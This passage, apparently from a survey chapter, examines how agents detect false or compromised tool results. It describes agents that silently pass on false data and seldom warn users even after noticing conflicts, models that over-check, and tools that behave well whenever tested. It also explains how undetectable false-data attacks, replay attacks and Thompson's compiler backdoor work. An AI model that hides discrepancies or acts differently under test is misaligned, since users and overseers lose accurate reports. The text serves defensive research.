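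The 84.2 is best read as evidence that a trained model can combine a tool's history with the details of a proposed action, given reliable measurements of both. Yan and colleagues list the constructed episodes, the fixed set of three probes and the choice between only two responses as limitations. The base-rate problem applies here too. If 1 final call in 10,000 were malicious, a defence with these error rates would reject more than 500 normal calls for each malicious one it stopped.

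### When to stop, and what to check at the end

De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one explanation reaches a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. The medical system stops when it expects no remaining test to change its estimate significantly. Neither rule depends on what the agent is about to do. An agent that only has to decide about a trailer can stop as soon as no probe it can run could improve that decision enough to justify running it.

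The earlier alarm left a 0.94% chance that the weather report was false, which justified spending an extra $150 on a heated trailer for $20,000 of seedlings. If a $5 call to the depot would settle the question, the expected cost falls to about $6.40, which covers the call and a 0.94% chance of needing the trailer. For a $400 load, the expected loss from trusting the report is only $3.76, less than the price of the call, so the agent should send the load unheated without calling or finding out which component was wrong.

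However, more testing may never expose a dormant tool. A tool that behaves well whenever it detects a test, or is set to misbehave only on one particular action, will pass any number of tests. For the same reason, a good record on cheap loads could not clear a tool that was set to misbehave on an expensive one.

The agent therefore also needs a check whenever it takes an action that could do serious harm. Zhou and colleagues tested servers that turned malicious later. Monitoring the real calls caught between 35% and 58% of these servers, and with five of the six models it caught more than the trial requests had. An agent cannot monitor a remote tool this way, so it can check only what it sends and what happens afterwards.

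Suppose a payment tool has handled small invoices correctly for a year, and the agent is about to use it to pay a carrier $20,000. Before sending the request, the agent can compare the amount and account number with the signed contract, check that every safeguard is on, and ask a person to approve the payment. These checks cover the request but not what the tool does with it, so the agent should also choose a form of payment that the firm can recall and, before the recall period ends, confirm with the carrier that the money arrived.

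## Attacks built to agree with the model

Diagnosis, trust scores and most probes depend on a symptom. An attacker who knows what the agent expects can avoid producing one by choosing false reports that fit those expectations. Engineers who study power grids and other sensor networks have worked out when this is possible and how many untampered reports it takes to prevent it.

### False readings that leave the residual unchanged

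A power company cannot measure everything it needs to know about its grid, so its control centre estimates the unknown quantities from meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the usual linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here *x* is the list of unknown quantities, *z* the list of readings and *e* the list of small measurement errors. *H* is a matrix, a table of numbers that gives what each meter should read for any values of the unknowns. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the actual readings minus the readings the estimate implies. The centre raises an alarm if the residual's overall size exceeds a threshold.

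The haulage firm could run the same test on two crates. One scale weighs the first crate, another weighs the second, and a joint scale weighs both. That gives three readings for two unknowns, and the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| | First scale | Second scale | Joint scale | Estimated weights | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 401 lb | 299 lb | 703 lb | 402 and 300 lb | −1, −1, +1 |
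| Crude attack | 501 lb | 299 lb | 703 lb | 469 and 267 lb | +32, +32, −32 |
| Careful attack | 501 lb | 299 lb | 803 lb | 502 and 300 lb | −1, −1, +1 |

The crude attack adds 100 lb to the first scale's reading only, which makes it inconsistent with the joint scale's reading. The careful attack adds 100 lb to both readings, so the estimate for the first crate is 100 lb too high but the residual is unchanged.

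The same trick works on any linear system. The attacker picks the error *c* that he wants in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

In the careful attack, *c* is (100, 0) and *Hc* is (100, 0, 100). Changing the threshold does not help, because the chance of detecting such an attack is no greater than the false-alarm rate, which is how often honest readings trigger an alarm (*Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids*, 2020).

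The attacker needs to control enough meters. Liu and colleagues prove that with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough for some undetectable attack. In the crate example, any two scales are enough. An attacker who controls only the first and second scales can add 100 lb to one reading and subtract 100 lb from the other, and their sum will still match the joint scale's reading.

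Far fewer meters can be enough if the attacker chooses them well. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that 10 were usually enough to introduce a specific error into one chosen quantity. At the grid's weakest point, an attacker needed only four to introduce some undetectable error.

The attacker also needs to know *H*, which power companies try to keep secret. But Liu and colleagues point out that a mapping service already listed every power plant and major substation in North America, and the 2020 paper describes attackers who learn the system from intercepted readings. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that false readings can also pass residual tests that replace the simplified linear model with the more accurate nonlinear equations for alternating current.

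An agent's equivalent of *H* is the set of relations it checks, such as whether an invoice adds up or whether two weather services agree. Attackers can guess most of these. A better defence is a reading the attacker cannot alter. If the firm owns the joint scale, someone who controls the other two scales can misreport how the weight is divided between the crates, but can't change the total.

### How many honest reports are enough

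In a simple special case, several sensors measure the same quantity. Every entry in *H* is then 1, so an undetectable attack has to add the same amount to every reading. If attackers have tampered with *s* of *n* sensors, and the other readings are exact, the agent can detect the false value whenever *s* is less than *n*, because at least one untampered reading will differ from it.

An agent with *n* sensors, of which an attacker may control up to *s*, can be sure of recovering the true value only if *n* is greater than 2*s*. If three thermometers read 20, 20 and 26 and the attacker controls at most one, the true temperature must be 20. If the attacker could control two, 26 may be the honest reading. If four thermometers read 20, 20, 26 and 26 and the attacker could control two, both values are equally possible.

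The readings do not reveal *s*, so the agent has to assume a limit on how many sensors an attacker could have reached. If that limit is wrong, the agent may confidently accept the false value. Tools that share a data source count as a single sensor.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give the general condition for systems that change over time. In their model, a matrix *A* moves the system's state forward by one step, and a matrix *C* gives the sensor readings for each state, as *H* does above. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout and can make them report anything. The agent can recover the starting state from *T* rounds of readings, despite *q* compromised sensors, exactly when every non-zero *d* satisfies:

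|supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)d)| > 2q

Here *d* is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp lists the sensors whose readings would differ between them. The condition therefore requires more than 2*q* sensors to be able to distinguish any two starting states at some point during the *T* rounds. If only four sensors can distinguish two states, an attacker who controls two of them can make those two report the wrong state. The agent then sees two sensors supporting each state, as with 20, 20, 26 and 26.

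Repeated readings can help because together they may reveal something that a single reading cannot. For example, two position reports sent an hour apart by a lorry's tracker give the lorry's average speed, which one report cannot.

The crates fail this test for even one bad scale, because two different sets of crate weights can give readings that differ on only two scales. That is why the crude attack could be detected but not traced to a particular scale. Its readings of 501, 299 and 703 lb have three possible explanations, each involving a different bad scale: the first crate weighs 404 lb, the second weighs 202 lb, or the two together weigh 800 lb.

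Fawzi and colleagues also prove that choosing the state that requires assuming the fewest compromised sensors gives the right answer whenever any method could guarantee it. This supports the preference for small diagnoses, but only while the attacker stays below the limit. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so they propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. For several readings of one quantity, this method gives the median. If an attacker changes the reading of 26 to 2,600, the average of the three thermometers rises from 22 to 880, but the median stays at 20.

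These limits assume that each sensor gives one reading to one central agent. If several agents have to agree, a traitor can tell each of them something different, as the freight service did with its two callers. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, and solving it requires more than three times as many participants as traitors.

Suppose one of three participants is a traitor. Ann tells Bob that the temperature is 20, and Carl tells Bob that Ann told him 26. Either Ann gave them different numbers or Carl is lying about what she said, and Bob cannot tell which. If a fourth participant, Dana, joins, then she, Bob and Carl can compare what Ann told each of them and take the majority. Larger groups have the same problem if a third of their members are traitors, because the traitors can act together as one of three equal blocs. Digital signatures remove this limit, since Carl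 could then show Bob exactly what Ann sent him.

### Recordings of normal behaviour

An attacker who controls every sensor can record normal readings and play them back later, without knowing *H*. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) traces research on these replay attacks to Stuxnet, a malicious program that targeted industrial control systems. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (Ahmed et al., 2022) explains that if the system is running steadily, the recording has the same statistical properties as live data. Residuals, profiles and comparisons between the sensors will therefore all look normal.

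Suppose the haulage agent controls the cooling unit in a refrigerated trailer. An intruder records a few hours of readings near 36°F, switches the cooling off and replays the recording while the load spoils.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed what is known as physical watermarking, which adds a small secret random signal to the controls and checks that its effect appears in the readings. The agent might flip a coin every ten minutes and raise or lower the thermostat by half a degree. Live readings will follow these changes, but a recording will follow the changes made when the intruder recorded it. If each change is clearly visible in the readings, the chance that an old recording matches 20 new coin flips is less than one in a million.

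The signal makes control slightly worse because it sometimes moves the trailer away from the best temperature. A larger signal shows up faster but disturbs the load more. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between control and detection. With noisy sensors, the agent also has to wait longer for a clear result, and the load may spoil in the meantime.

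The method fails if the attacker can read the agent's commands and predict how the trailer will respond, because he can then add the right response to his recording. It also doesn't detect an attacker who alters live readings instead of replaying old ones. If he subtracts 5°F from every reading, the half-degree changes still appear on schedule, and the agent reads 36°F when the trailer is at 41°F.

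In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call for active tests of this kind because an attacker who knows the system can defeat a detector that only observes. But an agent can run these tests only on something it can influence. It can adjust a trailer's thermostat, but not the weather in New York. It could send a random number with each weather query and require the tool to return it, which would expose an old reply. A compromised tool could still attach the new number to a false temperature, because the number has no effect on the weather, whereas the thermostat signal changes the temperature in the trailer.

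### Whether different checkers make different mistakes

The counting results assume that every sensor is a separate obstacle for the attacker. This holds for a second program or language model only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption. It compared 27 versions of one program, a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities each wrote a version from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more.

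Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have by chance, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult.

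Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 48 versions from five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two versions failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

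Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average for a vote would have been below one.

Using different models helps more than running the same model again. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that would be possible if the solutions failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and no combination was more reliable than the best model alone.

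Language models also tend to agree on wrong answers to factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

Some of that agreement may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each option was. Their 38 models still shared more wrong answers than expected. The excess was about half as large for pairs of models whose writing was least similar in structure as for pairs whose writing was most similar.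 Comparing writing structure might help an agent choose its checkers, but they did not test whether the less similar pairs work better together.

Two other results show how little a panel of models can add:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
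- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.77, averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

These results are consistent if a vote usually beats the average member of a group but not the best one. Voting is then most useful when the agent does not know which checker is best. It is less clear whether more capable models will make better panels. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across companies. However, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' coding failures overlapped less with those of other models.

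A second alarm is much weaker evidence of tampering when both checks tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier base-rate example, about 47% of the calls that failed two independent checks were real cases of tampering. If the second check also flagged half of the good calls that the first wrongly flagged, that figure would fall to 1.8%.

These measurements all come from ordinary questions and random tests, so they probably understate the risk from an attacker, who can search for an input that fools every checker and reuse it. An attacker who knew about the circle mistake could choose radar points that trigger it every time, and a vote among three programs would fail whenever two of them shared the mistake.

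### Catching a compromised compiler

Despite these limits, a second program can sometimes expose a compromised tool that inspection cannot. The best-known case involves compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so programmers use the existing compiler to build the next one.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to hide an attack in this cycle. He described a compiler with two secret additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it inserts a backdoor that also accepts a password known to the attacker. When it compiles a compiler, it inserts both additions into the new compiler.

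The attacker builds this compiler once, installs it and restores the original source code. Anyone who later compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler. The source code of both the compiler and the login program is clean, so reading it does not reveal the attack.

According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, Thompson carried out the attack within his own organisation. Someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, although a compiler that keeps compiling the same source should settle at a fixed size. The extra byte came from a bug in the backdoor that a more careful attacker would have avoided.

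David A. Wheeler later developed a more systematic reply, called diverse double-compiling. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler that the attacker is unlikely to have reached. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler should reproduce itself exactly when it compiles its own source. The test then has three steps:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new working copy. Its instructions will differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do the same job.
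2. Use the new copy to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two files should be identical, because the suspect and the new copy implement the same source code and must produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect contains Thompson's additions, nothing would cause the second compiler to insert them into the new copy, so the final files will differ.

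A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output, and it does not show which compiler is to blame. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same backdoor. The second compiler can have other bugs, or even other backdoors, as long as they do not affect this compilation. Even after a match, the source code itself could still be harmful.

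The test is hard to evade because the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack, so the attacker would have to compromise every compiler the defender might choose. The comparison is also exact, so even a single changed bit is a sign of tampering.

The haulage agent could use the same idea to check a remote freight calculator if the calculator's publisher releases the code and the rates. The agent can run its own copy on the same order, and the two charges should match to the cent. It cannot check the temperature in New York this way, because no program can compute the correct reading from published code alone.

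## Whether language-model agents notice wrong tool results

Language models can recognize that 72°F is an unlikely temperature for New York in January, but agents built on them often pass on implausible tool results without question.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Tools Fail* by giving five language models a broken calculator whose answers had a wrong digit, the wrong number of digits or a flipped sign. The models tended to copy these answers and make up a justification, and their accuracy was up to 47 points lower than without the calculator. Adding a sentence warning that the tool could be wrong recovered up to about 30 points.

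### Failures with and without an error message

Agents are much better at noticing a failure when the tool returns an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and introduced one fault per run. The fault was either an error message or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number 20 to 60 per cent too high or a list with an item missing.

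Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked. If they raised false alarms at that same rate on wrong values they had not recognised, they recognised only about 44% of the wrong values.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar contrast with four models working on real files and databases. When the computer refused access to a file, the agents gave no false answer in 78% of runs, usually because they admitted that they could not get the data. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The figure looked plausible, but counting the rows would have exposed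 the error.

The evidence conflicts on whether extended reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing agents' step-by-step reasoning made false answers 8.3 points more common. Kraishan found that three reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often than their ordinary versions. However, Kraishan's measure counts only what an agent writes after seeing the result, so it excludes problems that the agent noticed but did not mention. Reasoning probably helps somewhat, but it does not guarantee that an agent will notice a wrong result.

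### Replacing true results with false ones

Yang and colleagues, whose altered calculations came up at the start, tested 14 models with three tools. In each case they took a genuine result and changed only the part that mattered for the answer:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. The plausible false answers were once true or easy to confuse with the truth, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. Other versions used an unrelated answer ("11" as the chancellor) or an invented one ("Teslan Fengrave").
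- **Sub-agent.** Agents asked a second language model to summarise papers and novels. One version of each summary replaced a main claim with a false one, for example that a well-known AI design uses convolution instead of attention. Another kept the true claims and added a false one.
- **Code executor.** Agents ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided each result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, or by a larger one of up to 101. In half the problems they also flipped the sign.

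The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained the false content when a tool had delivered it. The override rate is the same measure, limited to questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption, plausible change | Override, plausible change | Adoption, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
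| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

The override rates are the more worrying figures because they measure how often models replaced a correct answer with the tool's wrong one. A model that had no answer of its own would have had little choice but to rely on the tool. All 14 models initially named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing the altered search results.

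Agents did better when a rough check was enough to expose the error. They adopted 56% of the plausible wrong numbers with the right sign, but only 15% of those with the sign flipped. They adopted 13% of wrong sums and 57% of wrong logarithms, which are much harder to estimate. An attacker would choose errors that pass such checks, so the average adoption rate of 35.5% for the code executor probably understates the danger from a deliberate attack.

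The most capable models in Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, also failed often. On 90 of the search questions, they adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the plausible false answers and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered each question only once with the false results, so the differences between them mean little. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, is likely between 14% and 55%.

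In longer tasks, one false result can make every later step wrong. In one test, six models had to look up a fact, match it to a number in a table and then do a calculation. They got more than 98% of these problems right when the tools worked correctly, but only 20% to 26% when both tools gave false results. In another test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report that contained a false claim, and they adopted the claim 94.7% of the time. The override rate in this test was 91.9%, though some of the correct answers without the report were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only four options.

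### When the tool and the model disagree

An agent should not always keep its own answer. Suppose it has probability *a* of being right about a question, the tool has probability *t*, and their errors are independent. If they give different answers, then:

odds that the agent is right and the tool wrong, against the reverse = *a*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *a*))

These odds favour the agent exactly when *a* is greater than *t*. If a search tool is right 95% of the time, an agent that is 99.9% sure of its answer about Laika should keep it, because the odds are about 53 to 1 in the agent's favour. An agent that is only 70% sure who holds some political office should believe the tool, because the odds are about 8 to 1 in the tool's favour.

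Some of the adoption that Yang and colleagues measured was therefore reasonable, because many of their search questions concern facts that change, and a model's knowledge of those may be months out of date. Gemini 3 made the opposite mistake when it rejected the correct year. The search test also left the agent with only its memory to check the tool against, because follow-up searches returned the same false answer and the researchers had removed the true one. But the override rate was 54% even for facts that never change.

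*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that tools do the most damage when the model's support for its own answer is already stronger than the support the tool can be expected to provide, as the formula predicts. A model that readily revises its answers corrects weak beliefs but also overwrites strong, correct ones. The paper's remedy is to predict when outside evidence is likely to do more harm than good and protect the model's answer in those cases.

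Ordinary tool errors seem to overturn fewer correct answers than carefully planted errors do. In *ToolGate* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions about images, a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. These errors arose in normal use, and nobody designed them to be believable. The tasks in *ToolGate* also differ too much from the search questions for a close comparison.

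More capable models may not be better at resisting false tool results. In the study by Yang and colleagues, larger models generally adopted fewer false results, but not with every tool. Wang and Vemuri (2026) found the reverse in *When the Tool Decides*, where the tool was a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. Agents adopted its output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. Relying on the tool could also hurt the stronger models more, because they could have found better answers by themselves.

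### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Many agents that pass on a false result show signs of having noticed something wrong. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, and nearly every model did so with the code executor.

The written reasoning of two Qwen models gives more direct evidence. In runs where they adopted a plausible wrong number from the code executor, they had mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time. These figures may overstate how often the models suspected the tool, because the researchers also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts. The models had also written down the correct answer in 64% to 73% of the same runs, which is stronger evidence.

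Across the search and code tests, the agents warned users in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and the figure is 1.5% without that model.

Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models. They used only runs of the code executor in which the agent had accepted the number it received. The classifiers used the activity just after the result arrived to predict whether that number was true or false. They scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

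So the models' internal activity held enough information to expose the false numbers, even though the models repeated them in their answers. A classifier that reads this activity could warn developers of false results, but nobody has shown that one trained on altered arithmetic would recognise a false temperature or document. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet does not normally have.

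The gap may come partly from how agents understand their task. The prompt for the code executor included the sentence "Use the tool to solve the problem." An agent could read this as a request to report whatever the tool returned.

The executor multiplied every number it printed by the same factor throughout a problem, so rerunning the calculation would give the same false answer. The agent could have exposed the fault by asking the executor to print the number 1. If it printed 1.07, for example, the agent could have divided the false answer by 1.07 to recover the true one.

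### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues then gave six models the same false content in different ways. The models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the user stated it in the prompt and 3.8% when it appeared as background text under the heading "Context".

Yang and colleagues caution that, besides the source of the answer, the conditions differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange ran, so the results don't necessarily show that models trust tools far more than people. An agent with a tool wrote a program and then read its output, while an agent without one received a sum and someone else's answer, and could do the sum itself. The models without a tool probably did the sum themselves, given that accuracy was about 3 points lower when the user gave them a correct number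 than when the tool did.

The search results support this reading. Models adopted false search content 75.4% of the time when it came from the tool, 77.4% when it came from the user and 82.7% when it appeared as background text. The source made little difference because the models could not work out these answers themselves. Having a calculator may discourage a model from doing arithmetic it could have done, as it does with people. A model that rejects a false number in a prompt may still accept it from a tool, so agents are best tested with real tool calls.

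### Prompts, labels and training

The simplest remedy is an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. Under "Compare", the agent had to check the result against its own knowledge and the task. Under "Verify", it had to run a different kind of check if the result conflicted with what it knew. Under "Disclose", it had to report any conflict and explain its choice. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy when the tool's results were correct, and the second is how often the agent adopted plausible false results.

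| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

"Verify" offers the best balance, since it reduced adoption of false results with all three tools and barely lowered accuracy. It might do better in practice than in the search test, where every follow-up search also returned false results. The effects varied greatly between models. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false numbers from 60% to 31% but hardly changed Gemma-4-31B's. Nearly all the accuracy loss from "Compare" in web search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

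Labels on the search results helped less. Even when instructed to consider the label, models adopted 70.3% of false results marked as low-reliability and 74.9% of those marked as high-reliability. They still adopted 71.5% of results with a stated reliability of 0.10. Naming a source made little difference, with adoption at 72.4% for Wikipedia and 71.1% for the social network X. Without the instruction, no label had a clear effect. In an attack, the tool's operator could also mark every false result as reliable, so the labels would have to come from someone else.

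Further training produced small gains at best. Yang and colleagues showed three models pairs of responses to the same false result and trained them to prefer the one that resisted it. This lowered adoption by 1 to 5 points. Training on examples of successful runs, including some that resisted false results, raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by about 10 points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by about 9. Each experiment used only a few hundred examples, so they are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve by including unreliable tools throughout a model's training.

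The last remedy, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers measured how that activity differs on average between false and correct results, then added some of the difference during the test to shift the activity toward its pattern for false results. Adding a small amount reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of false numbers from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%. The model still got every problem right when the tool's results were correct. The same amount lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption by only 3 points and cut its accuracy with false results from 17% to 7%.

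### Why distrusting everything does not help

At the strongest setting, Qwen3-30B adopted only 3% of the false numbers, the lowest rate for any remedy in the study, but mainly because it had almost stopped giving right answers. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 10% when the tool returned correct results, and was 2% when the tool returned false ones.

An agent's trust is well calibrated if tools it trusts at 90% are right about 90% of the time. An agent that distrusts every tool is as badly calibrated as one that trusts every tool, and it usually makes more mistakes, because most results are true. Without tools, the 14 models correctly answered an average of 85.3% of the arithmetic problems and 54.7% of the search questions. Ignoring the calculator would therefore be better than always believing it only if the calculator was wrong more than 14.7% of the time. For the search engine, the figure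 would be 45.3%.

The same calculation applies to milder suspicion, such as the "Compare" instruction tested by Yang and colleagues. On the same documents, adding the instruction lowered accuracy with honest sub-agents by 4.5 points and adoption of false claims by 9.8 points. Even if every rejected false claim became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 31% of the reports were false. At lower rates, it can still be justified when accepting a false claim would do far more harm than missing a true one.

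Chu and Huang (2026) measured calibration more directly in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, check it or help it. The rules state the partner's reliability and the penalty for each choice, so the researchers could calculate the best decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios (97%). The newer GPT-6 Luna did so in 75% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62%.

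In one group of scenarios, the models' most common error was checking too much. In 32 of these scenarios, testing the partner cost more than it was worth, but six of the seven models often bought a test anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Of the 108 such tests across all models, 61 could not have led to a better decision, whatever the result. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but would reduce the model's expected losses by only 0.046.

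Claude Sonnet 5 therefore looks too cautious in these scenarios and too trusting in the search experiment, where it adopted 59% of the false answers. The two results are compatible because the scenarios included a warning that the model's partner was unreliable and a test the model could buy, while the false search results came with no such warning. The model seems to have trouble deciding when to be suspicious, and making it more suspicious in general would worsen its needless checking.

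### When later tool calls are honest

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports results that look much more encouraging. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered a question correctly by looking up several facts, replaced one important tool result with a false, missing or irrelevant one, and let the agent continue from there. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, 87.5% of the graded answers were still correct.

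The main reason is probably that every later tool call returned correct results. An agent that looked up the fact again, or came across it while searching for something else, would find the right answer, whereas in the search test by Yang and colleagues it would have found the same false one. The ICML study also used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly, so it left out the hardest ones.

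In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the right answer but never acknowledged that an earlier result was wrong. When this happens, the user doesn't learn that a tool gave false information and may do so again. The agent often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but it usually missed fluent false statements.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested how much an agent's recovery from a false tool result depends on the evidence it sees later. Their agents answered questions about tables, such as which store had the highest revenue, and a program altered the tool's reply while leaving the table unchanged. In one experiment, 24 tasks began with a false result, and the agent then either started again or reviewed its first attempt. The researchers ran each version of each task twice. When the tool then returned correct data, the agents were right in 48 of 48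 restarts and 47 of 48 reviews. They were never right, in restarts or reviews, when it returned false data again.

An agent that simply tries again can therefore appear to have detected the fault. On a larger set of 118 tasks with one false result each, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% at the first attempt and on all of them when it started over without seeing its first answer. An elaborate checklist of things to verify did no better than starting over, at 97%. When the tool could give false results repeatedly, there were 101 runs in which the agent checked the false answer and still adopted it. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned false data.

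Requiring an agent to check its work can still help when it has another way to find the answer. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 maths problems and falsified at most one tool result in each. Without a check, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for Haiku and 81% for Sonnet. When the software stopped every first answer and asked the model to check its work, both models got all the problems right. Each model wrongly doubted a good result in only 1 of the 31 runs where no result was falsified.

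Making the check optional largely removed the benefit. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 85% when the models could choose whether to call a separate verifier, because they seldom did. One version of the verifier went unused in 47 of 54 runs. Kraishan found that asking agents to briefly check every result made no difference, with detection of wrong values at 60.6% before and 59.6% after. The maths problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and 11 of the 55 successful runs with a required check had just repeated the same call and received a correct answer.

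For the haulage firm, this suggests building the check into the agent's software so that the model cannot skip it. The software could hold any booking for valuable seedlings until the agent has compared the forecast with an independent source.

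## Systems that name the failed component and work around it

A check built into the software can stop an agent from acting on a false forecast, but the firm still has to deliver its seedlings. Something must identify the failed component and finish the job without it. *AWDRAT* (Balzer, Shrobe and colleagues, 2006) describes a complete system that does both. The system turns much of the plan Shrobe and Doyle published in 2001 into working software.

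AWDRAT fits around an existing program. The name is short for architectural differencing (comparing what a program does with what it should do), wrappers, diagnosis, recovery, adaptivity and trust management. Its designers tried it on a military mission planner, in which users plot flights on a map by clicking buttons.

### One corrupted image, from symptom to recovery

The planner loaded its images with a fast library written in C. At the time, the library had a real flaw that a malformed image could exploit. Suppose an attacker plants such an image, and his code tries to connect to an outside computer as soon as the planner loads the image.

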